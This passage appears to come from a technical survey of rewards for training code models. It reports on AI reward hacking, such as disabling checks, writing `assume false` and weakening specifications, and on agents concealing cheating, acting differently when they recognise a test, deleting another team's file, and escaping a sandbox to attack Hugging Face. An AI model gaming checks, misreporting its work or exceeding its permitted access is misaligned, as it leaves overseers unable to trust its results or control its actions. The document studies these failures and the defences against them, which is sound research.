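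After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, several learned to hack within 100 steps, and the worst ended with hack rates above 96%. Their ability to solve the game without hacking stagnated or declined. However, Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero, and those of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data. In all three small models they tested, hacking took off later at 5% than at the higher shares, and in two of them it also levelled off at a lower rate.

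The examples affected how the models cheated as well as how often. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always hacked by disabling the check, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. Fine-tuning had apparently made one trick common enough to turn up during training and be reinforced.

Rare tricks are more likely to appear in large training runs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated over 100 million attempts at coding and other tasks. At that scale, a trick that a model tries once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times, and each success could make the model more likely to try it again.

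### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The hacks that models learned in the arithmetic game carried over to ordinary programming problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of transfer in a model they had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. In the main runs, they kept only problems that the model found hard to solve honestly. The model also learned to cheat without this selection, but more slowly.

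They then evaluated versions of the model from different points in training. The evaluations included simple questions in a chat, scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone, and a realistic coding session in which the model could sabotage the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released earlier, showed no misalignment in any of these evaluations.

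This may depend on how the model learns about the cheats. Anthropic had told its model that they existed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models had to discover them through reinforcement learning, and they learned to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. The paper also describes a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found wider misalignment at low rates that varied a lot between runs. Its environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's, so the disagreement is unresolved. If Anthropic's result holds in ordinary training, a badly protected test suite could do more damage than a similarity reward, whose known effects are limited to the code.

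### How often current models cheat

Cheating has been common among leading models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they evidently knew that users didn't want them. In 2026, the UK institute AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that agents sometimes cheat even when told not to, and even mention that instruction in their reasoning.

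The latest figures are much lower for some developers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's published results with others that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
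|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same developer generally took forbidden shortcuts less often. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model had a far lower rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rates cover forbidden shortcuts in general, not only gaming a test suite. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

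A low rate may also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment was quick and used only one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, so other tests may overstate how honestly it behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

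A model's own account of what it did is only a partial check for cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), as cited by MIRI, found that 72% of cheating episodes contained an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning, which leaves more than a quarter without one. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

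### Defences and their effects

Each defence blocks only some ways of cheating. Hidden tests work well against hard-coding, since a program that contains only the visible answers will usually fail on new inputs. In *EvilGenie*, no program with hard-coded answers to a clear problem passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so a reward that required passing both would have given all of them zero.

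Hidden tests were less effective against heuristic solutions. Six of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden ones. The researchers had drawn the hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so a program that exploited a bias in the collection, such as too many cases with the answer 0, benefited from it on both sets of tests. Hidden tests from a different source would be harder for such programs to pass.

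A test also stops being fully hidden once it contributes to the reward. The model never sees the test, but training reinforces code that passes it, so over many attempts the model can learn the test's peculiarities. Developers therefore need some tests that play no part in training. In self-improving code agents, such tests showed that a growing number of runs improved only the visible score.

Grading in a separate environment protects against altered tests. The trainer takes only the solution from the agent's workspace and runs it with a clean copy of the tests that the agent could never edit. In the arithmetic game, the researchers' true reward works this way. It gives zero to a model that changes the target or disables the check, so training on it would not have reinforced either trick. Separate grading does not prevent `return x == 1`, which needs no tampering.

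Rewarding behaviour by running tests also depends on a sandbox that the model can't escape. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

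Extra tests address honest mistakes as well as cheating. The easiest to add are those a project already has, and running all of them eliminated 7.8% of the passing patches in the SWE-bench study. Generated tests find more faults but need checking. Only 22 of the 77 inspected patches that behaved differently from the reference were certainly wrong, so a reward of zero for any difference would also have rejected 55 patches that were not certainly wrong. It would also have made the model copy the reference's incidental behaviour, a milder form of the problem with similarity rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a generated test to the suite once it has identified an actually incorrect patch. For security patches, the stricter checks in *PATCHBENCH* had a much larger effect, nearly halving the average success rate.

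Reviewing the solutions that pass can catch what tests miss. Gabor and colleagues asked several language models to classify the agents' programs as legitimate, heuristic or hacked. On clear problems, GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes that the human reviewers could find, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the sample contained only 12 real cases, and people reviewed mainly the programs that some automatic method had flagged, so they would have missed a cheat that escaped every method. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent has used one. Whether to use a model's verdict as the reward is a separate question, because training would then favour programs that exploit the judge's mistakes too.

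Rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop its teammates from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. These agents were not in training, so the result concerns what agents copy from each other rather than what a reward reinforces. But developers who train agents on a shared record of earlier attempts would have to remove rejected cheats, because labelling them as failed would not stop other agents from copying them.

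## Rewarding code that meets a machine-checked specification

A program verifier covers all of a program's inputs at once, so it can catch rare bugs that tests miss. Someone first has to write a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets it, and the reward is 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 otherwise.

### How a verifier produces a reward

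A specification consists mainly of preconditions, which state what inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks them `requires` and `ensures`. This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
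  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition rules out the empty list, which has no largest number. The postconditions require that no number in the list exceed `m` and that `m` be in the list.

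The verifier can't simulate the loop for every list length, so it relies on invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through the loop. It checks that they hold when the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postconditions when the loop ends. The invariants here mean that `m` is the largest of the first `i` numbers. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so `m` is the largest number in the whole list. The verifier also checks that the loop ends and that the code never reads beyond the list.

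Each check is a proof obligation, a formula that must be true for all values of its variables. Dafny sends these formulas to an automatic solver, which searches for values that make them false. In the running example, the postcondition is that the function returns true exactly when `x > 0`. Candidate A returns `x < 0`, and the solver finds that this violates the postcondition at `x = 1`. Candidate B returns `0 < x`, which satisfies the postcondition for every `x`, so B passes despite its different wording.

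Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, a proof assistant, the proof is a separate text, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Writing the proof can be much harder than writing the code. *VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems. Given the specification and correct code, it completed the proof for only 13.95%. At that success rate, an all-or-nothing reward would give zero to most correct programs.

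### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and its only postcondition is that the output `s` is in ascending order:

```
forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
```

(`|s|` is the length of `s`.) A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no pair in the wrong order. The proof is valid and covers every input, but the function is useless.

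To fix this, the specification can also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, as in the property-based tests for a list of players. This requirement has to count repetitions, or the function could turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3]. With both postconditions, every input has exactly one permitted output, and the programmer may use any sorting method.

A model can learn to exploit such gaps during training without being shown them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reward from a Dafny verifier rose sharply, partly because the model wrote programs that exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. A new run excluded underspecified and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers using the verifier's feedback. In that run, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and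 the training method both changed, so the results don't show how much of the earlier rise was due to weak specifications.

A verifier may also accept a program that has no postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny code for translation into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. Most of the code was good, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. But Dafny's result would have been almost useless as a training reward, because it was the same for nearly every program.

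Vempaty and colleagues propose an automatic check that takes less than ten milliseconds. It requires at least one postcondition to refer to a function or predicate (a named true-or-false condition) from a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs met this requirement. The check can reject a meaningful postcondition that a programmer wrote out in full without a named predicate. It can also accept a worthless one. If a predicate called `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes.

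The researchers' own system applies this check to every component. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

### Impossible preconditions and unproved assumptions

A model that can edit the specification can make the task easier by changing the precondition. No number satisfies `x > 0 && x < 0`, so a function with this precondition has no permitted inputs. Any claim about all its permitted inputs is then true, and the verifier accepts whatever code the model writes. A less obvious trick is to restrict a sorting function to lists of at most one element, which are always in order.

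The model can also skip the proof without changing the specification. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Programmers can use both to postpone parts of a proof. But anything follows from a contradiction, so a model that writes `assume false` can "prove" that candidate A is correct.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a grader that blocks both tricks. Their model works as an agent that can run the verifier, read its error messages and revise its program over up to 20 turns. For each submission, the grader extracts the specification from the program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also searches for unproved assumptions and for instructions that exclude code from verification, except where the task's author put them there.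 The submission then gets a score in one of these ranges:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

Partial proofs earn credit according to the proof obligations they meet. The grader sorts these into categories, such as postconditions and safety checks. If category c has N_c obligations, of which e_c fail, and its weight is w_c, the partial score is

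Ω = Σ w_c × max(0, N_c − e_c)/N_c ÷ Σ w_c.

Suppose a task has two postconditions with a category weight of 1 and four safety checks with a category weight of 0.5. A program that fails one postcondition and nothing else scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or 0.67. The grader fixes the number of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the invariant `true`.

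On held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code, training with the partial-credit reward raised the share of tasks the model completed with a verified program from 66.1% to 93.5%. An all-or-nothing reward under the same settings reached 71.0%. These percentages and the others reported for this test are consistent with a test set of 62 programs, which would mean a lead of 14 programs for the partial-credit reward.

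Partial credit may have worked better here than in Li and colleagues' experiments with tests because a nearly complete proof earns much less than a complete one, which gets a bonus of 2, twice the highest partial score. However, the two projects differ in many other ways.

Ma and colleagues also use reference proofs, but they don't compare wording. In tasks where the model only has to supply the proof for existing code, the grader takes intermediate claims from the reference proof and checks whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. If every attempt in a GRPO group is a complete proof, training will still favor those that also establish the reference's intermediate claims, although proofs that reason differently are just as valid.

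### When the model writes the specification

Most programming tasks come with a description in ordinary language, so developers may want the model to write the specification too. Scoring that specification by its resemblance to a reference would repeat the original error. Take the ordering condition above as the reference, and consider two alternatives:

```
forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] >= s[j]
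forall k :: 0 < k < |s| ==> s[k-1] <= s[k]
```

The upper specification changes one character of the reference, so it requires descending order. The lower one compares each element only with its neighbour but is equivalent to the reference. SWE-RL's text formula gives the wrong specification 0.98 and the correct one 0.80.

A verifier can compare meaning instead of text. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code. Their initial reward checked only whether the code compiled and met the generated specification. The models learned to omit clauses that were hard to prove and to write trivial ones. The share of specifications that passed the verifier rose, while the share at least as strong as the reference specification fell.

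The researchers therefore added a reward for refining the reference specification, which means permitting at least the same inputs and guaranteeing at least as much about the output. With R for the reference and G for the generated specification, the verifier must prove two conditions:

- R_pre ⇒ G_pre
- (R_pre and G_post) ⇒ R_post

The condition on preconditions rules out `x > 0 && x < 0`, which permits no inputs, unless the reference permits none either. The condition on postconditions rules out a sorting specification that requires only order, because an ordered output need not contain the same elements as the input. The neighbour-by-neighbour version of the ordering requirement passes because it implies the original.

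Together, these conditions mean that any code that provably meets G also meets the reference specification, even if the model never saw that specification. If the reference permits an input, G permits it too by the precondition rule, so the code's output satisfies G_post. By the postcondition rule, that output also satisfies R_post.

Without the proof that the code meets G, a model could pass the refinement test by writing `false` as its postcondition, because `false` implies every other postcondition. No program that terminates on a permitted input can satisfy `false`. Yan and colleagues always gave their models the code, so the verifier could catch this trick. A grader that scores a specification on its own needs some other evidence that a program can meet it.

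With the refinement reward, slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier, but their quality stopped falling. On 300 programs that each combined several functions, 14.0% of the largest model's specifications passed the verifier, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The model also wrote new postconditions, including one that specified the exact value of each element of a method's output. That condition appeared in neither the training data nor 128 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. Refinement permits such additions, while a similarity reward would tend to discourage them.

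However, refinement depends on a good reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references in *Re:Form*, and the verifier checked only that the code met them. If a reference for a sorting function requires only that the output be as long as the input, a generated specification with only that requirement will earn the full reward.

### Requiring equivalence to one reference

*CLEVER* (2025) is stricter than *Re:Form*. It adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean and asks a model to write a specification from the description alone, then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed only one problem.

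Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) reran the benchmark with three newer agents, which completed up to 59 problems. The researchers found that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 15 cases, the reference said "P and Q" where it should have said "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list can reasonably say "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element". If it instead says "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element", no function can meet it for an empty list.

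Thirteen other references were sound, but the description could defensibly be read in other ways. Disagreements often concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered. Over three rounds of prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 problems but proved equivalence to the reference for only 67. The agents themselves made most of the validity judgments, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's. Requiring equivalence to one reference therefore penalizes correct answers that differ from it, as similarity rewards do, but it doesn't penalize differences in wording.

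The equivalence test also accepts some worthless proofs. It requires a proof that, for every program f, f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when f meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, this claim is true however much P and Q differ. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

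*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, tests generated postconditions separately for soundness and completeness. A postcondition is sound if it rejects every output that the reference postcondition rejects, and complete if it accepts every output that the reference accepts. A language model first tries to prove both properties. Its attempts are rarely conclusive, according to Sosso and colleagues, so the benchmark also uses test cases. For sorting [3, 1, 2], a sound and complete postcondition accepts [1, 2, 3] but rejects [] and [3, 2, 1].

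*VeriContest* likewise runs each specification on correct cases and on altered ones that it should reject. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's checks to 1,316 programs that had passed the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535, or 40.7%, passed every check, which suggests that a model's specification is often wrong or incomplete even when its code is right. The altered cases expose an incomplete specification only if they include an output that the specification wrongly permits.

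### Proving that two programs behave alike

If developers have a reference implementation but no specification, they can try to prove that the model's program always gives the same output as the reference. This is called equivalence checking, and chip designers routinely use it to confirm that an optimised circuit still behaves like the original.

The tool connects both circuits to the same inputs, adds a gate that signals any difference between their outputs, and uses a solver to check whether any input can activate that signal. If none can, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns an input on which the outputs differ. For a lock that should open for one 32-bit code, random testing would almost certainly miss a faulty design that never opens, but a solver would quickly find the code.

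For circuits with memory, the tool also has to account for the states they can reach. VeriSeek's tree comparison gave a perfect score to the counter that runs to 12 instead of 9. An equivalence checker would follow both counters from 0 and find that they differ on the tenth tick, when one returns to 0 and the other moves on to 10. A solver can still take too long on some circuits, such as large multipliers.

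Software is harder to check because loops may run any number of times and data may grow without limit. A common compromise is bounded checking, in which the tool expands each loop into a fixed number of copies and compares the programs only on inputs that need no more iterations than that. It covers every combination of values within the bound, but misses bugs that appear only beyond it. With a bound of 10, for example, it can't detect that a sorting function fails only on lists of more than 16 elements.

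An equivalence reward gives no credit for resembling the reference's text. But like differential testing, it requires the model's program to reproduce the reference's bugs and arbitrary choices, whereas a specification can leave such choices open.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs in them.

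According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned 239 existing fuzz tests into specifications, so it didn't have to describe everything each library should do. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each specification requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

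The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't need to because the kernel checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

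The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover programs that run several threads at once, load other libraries while running, or encounter hardware faults. The proofs concern compiled code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs, but they depend on the processor model. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux process that runs an x86 program.

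Proving that a program doesn't crash also does little to show that it does its job. A library for reading image files would meet the specification if it exited as soon as it started. This matters little for existing libraries, because people wrote them to be useful, not to satisfy this specification. But if the specification were used as a training reward for new code, a program that exited immediately would earn the reward, as the empty list does in the sorting example. In one case the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format.

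### Cost and the correctness of the specification

The traditional objection to verification is that it takes too much work. Yan and colleagues cite about 20 person-years for the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and about 220 hours for two computer scientists to annotate 50 entry-level programs. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

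In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would remove much of this effort. A model can safely make mistakes in a proof because the checker rejects anything invalid and the model can try again. The 123-library project supports that argument. Verification still takes computing time, since a training run may need thousands of proof attempts and a solver can run for a long time on each before failing.

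The argument doesn't extend to specifications, because the checker has nothing to compare them with. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. They still see value in incomplete formal work, and discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a formal version of a software project and produced 16 sets of bug fixes without having to prove all the code correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about verification, but points out that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean many things.

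Some requirements are hard or impossible to state formally. A programmer can specify that a list is in order, but not easily that an error message is helpful or a page is pleasant to read. Even when a specification is possible, it may be long. The median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues used to test verification on issues from real Python projects.

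SWE-Proof also verifies a separate model of the required behaviour rather than the project's own code. After training, the agent produced verified programs for all the held-out tasks. When it also had to repair the actual project, its patches passed the hidden tests for 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6% before training. The training evidently helped with real code, but a proof about the model did not guarantee a working patch.

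Even specifications that people write carefully can be wrong. *CLEVER* has 161 problems, and 80 of its reference specifications are flawed. Automated tests had flagged only 18 of the problems as defective. Attempts to prove programs correct also missed errors, because agents managed to write verified programs for many of the flawed specifications. Comparing the references with independently written specifications revealed far more of the errors.

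Specifications can also be tested against software that people already trust. As part of the 123-library work, according to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that this account was accurate, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Random programs can still miss an error in a specification, but developers can run them before training starts and correct the errors they find, so that every later attempt is checked against the corrected specification.

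## Judges, rubrics and mixed rewards

Many tasks have no usable tests or formal specification. Others have tests that nearly every attempt fails, so a pass/fail reward rarely distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Developers address both problems by adding a second score to the test results or by having a language model grade the code. Resemblance to a reference can be that second score, provided it can't outweigh correctness.

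### Resemblance as partial credit

*VeriReason*, which trains models to write Verilog with GRPO, gives a design

- 2.0 if it passes every test in its testbench;
- 0.1 plus its tree similarity to the reference if it fails but parses;
- 0 if it doesn't parse.

Tree similarity runs from 0 to 1, so a failing design gets at most 1.1. The measure compares modules, ports and other constructs separately. For each type, it gives credit for covering the reference's elements and subtracts points for elements the reference lacks, which discourages padding.

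No failing design can outscore a passing one under this scheme, but a policy that fails more often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 40% of the time and its failures have a tree similarity of 0.3. Its average reward is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.04. Another policy passes 10% of the time, but its failures have a tree similarity of 0.9. Its average reward is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.10.

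Resemblance also becomes the only source of differences in reward when every design in a GRPO group fails. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.1, so failing designs with similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 produce the same update as they would under a pure similarity reward.

The training curves suggest that this happened often. The 7-billion-parameter model's average reward stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so at most a third of its designs passed. The standard deviation of the rewards was between 0.09 and 0.14, but it would be at least 0.30 in a group of eight with both passing and failing designs. If the curve shows the average standard deviation within groups, then in at least half of the groups the designs either all passed or all failed. Groups in which every design passes give no update, and in groups where every design fails but parses, tree similarity alone determines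 the update.

The developers filtered out problems that were too hard, but the filter doesn't prevent this. It kept problems on which eight trial attempts had an average reward between 0.3 and 1.8 and a standard deviation above 0.1. Eight failing designs with similarities spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.7 would meet both conditions.

GRPO raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 63.4% to 69.8% on VerilogEval's machine-written descriptions and from 43.4% to 47.9% on its human-written ones. The ablations compare whole training stages and never remove the tree term, so they don't show whether rewarding resemblance helped, hurt or had no effect.

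### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the added rewards that can never change which policy is best. In its setting, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward for each move. For a model that writes code, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each new token is a move.

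They give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Discounted and added up over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, these extras come to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. The starting state is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the final state always has a potential of zero, the extras therefore add the same constant to every answer, and all policies keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of reward for moves is guaranteed to be safe, apart from rescaling the original reward.

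*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, illustrates it with a simulated bicycle. In 1998, researchers rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of +1, so the agent earns more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching a goal worth 100. With potentials, the step back also subtracts the 3 that the step forward added, and the two steps together give −2.

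Suppose the potential of an unfinished program is its similarity to the reference, and γ is 1. A token that raises the similarity by 0.05 earns a reward of 0.05. When the program is finished, the potential has to drop to zero, which cancels everything the model has gained. A similarity bonus on finished code omits this cancellation and leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the part that can change the best policy in tasks that end.

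Adding the repayment would make the bonus safe but useless to most GRPO trainers. They score whole programs, so every program in a group would receive the same extra amount, which disappears when the trainer subtracts the mean. The model would still learn nothing from a group in which every program failed. Potentials can help only algorithms that credit individual tokens or steps. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on predicted answer length, describes such shaping as redistributing the final reward over tokens. It also notes that the standard guarantee holds only if the potential stays fixed while the policy trains.

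Resemblance may not be a good potential even there. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the expected reward from that state onward under the best policy. For an unfinished program, this is roughly the chance of completing it correctly, so resemblance is useful only as far as it predicts that chance.

Rewarding an agent for intermediate achievements, such as opening the right file, raises the same issue. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time bonus may change which runs the reward favours, and bonuses at every step can favour longer runs.

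### Sums, gates and fading

Most developers who reward both passing tests and resembling the reference do without the theorem's guarantee and choose a formula that limits the harm from rewarding resemblance. The table shows the results of four formulas for four programs, all of which parse. The test result is 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

| Reward | Correct, similarity 0.9 | Correct, similarity 0.3 | Wrong, similarity 0.95 | Wrong, similarity 0.4 |
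|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result + 2 × similarity | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| Test result + 0.5 × similarity | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| VeriReason's rule | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Similarity added only after passing | 1.90 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |

If similarity has a weight of 2, a wrong program that resembles the reference can score higher than a correct one that doesn't. Any weight below 1 prevents this, but the policy with the highest reward is then the one whose correct programs look most like the reference. VeriReason counts similarity only for programs that fail, so all correct programs get the same reward and training doesn't favor the reference's style among them.

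The opposite gate, in the last row, adds the second score only after a program passes. It can't help when every program in a group fails, and if the second score is similarity, the gate narrows the range of correct solutions. It makes more sense for qualities that matter only in working code. Masud and colleagues give the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model for good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests.

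Under GRPO, giving similarity a small weight limits its influence less than it appears to. If every program in a group fails, the rewards are w × S, where w is the weight and S the similarity. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are proportional to w, so w cancels out of the advantages, and a weight of 0.001 produces practically the same update as a weight of 2.

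The same cancellation undermines fading, in which the trainer gradually reduces the added reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, PIES, which leaves only the original reward by the end of training. In GRPO, fading weakens the influence of similarity in groups with both passes and failures, but in groups where every program fails, similarity keeps nearly its full influence until its weight reaches zero or becomes so small that the constant added to avoid dividing by zero outweighs the standard deviation. A developer who wants a gradual transition would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation, or skip a growing share of the groups without a passing program. A staged schedule, which replaces one reward with the next, avoids the problem by removing the similarity term outright. None of these methods brings back correct solutions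 that the policy stopped writing while similarity was still rewarded.

Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on rewards for software tasks and found that fixed weighted sums were common. Where code can run, they think similarity should only supplement execution, so they advise against sums in which high similarity can make up for failed tests and favor gates or filters instead. Similarity is still their first choice for tasks such as describing code in ordinary language, where researchers usually define success as agreement with a reference text.

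This advice is based on existing literature, which has gaps, rather than on new experiments. Masud and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the rank correlation between each proxy and the test results, to watch during training for rewards that rise while accuracy does not, and to test the effect of removing each reward term. Removing the tree term from VeriReason's reward would be one such test.

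### Grading code against a rubric

Without tests to gate the reward, developers may use a model to judge the code. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade* assessed only whether a patch meant the same as the human one. With a rubric, the judge instead checks the code against a list of specific requirements, and doesn't need to see the human patch.

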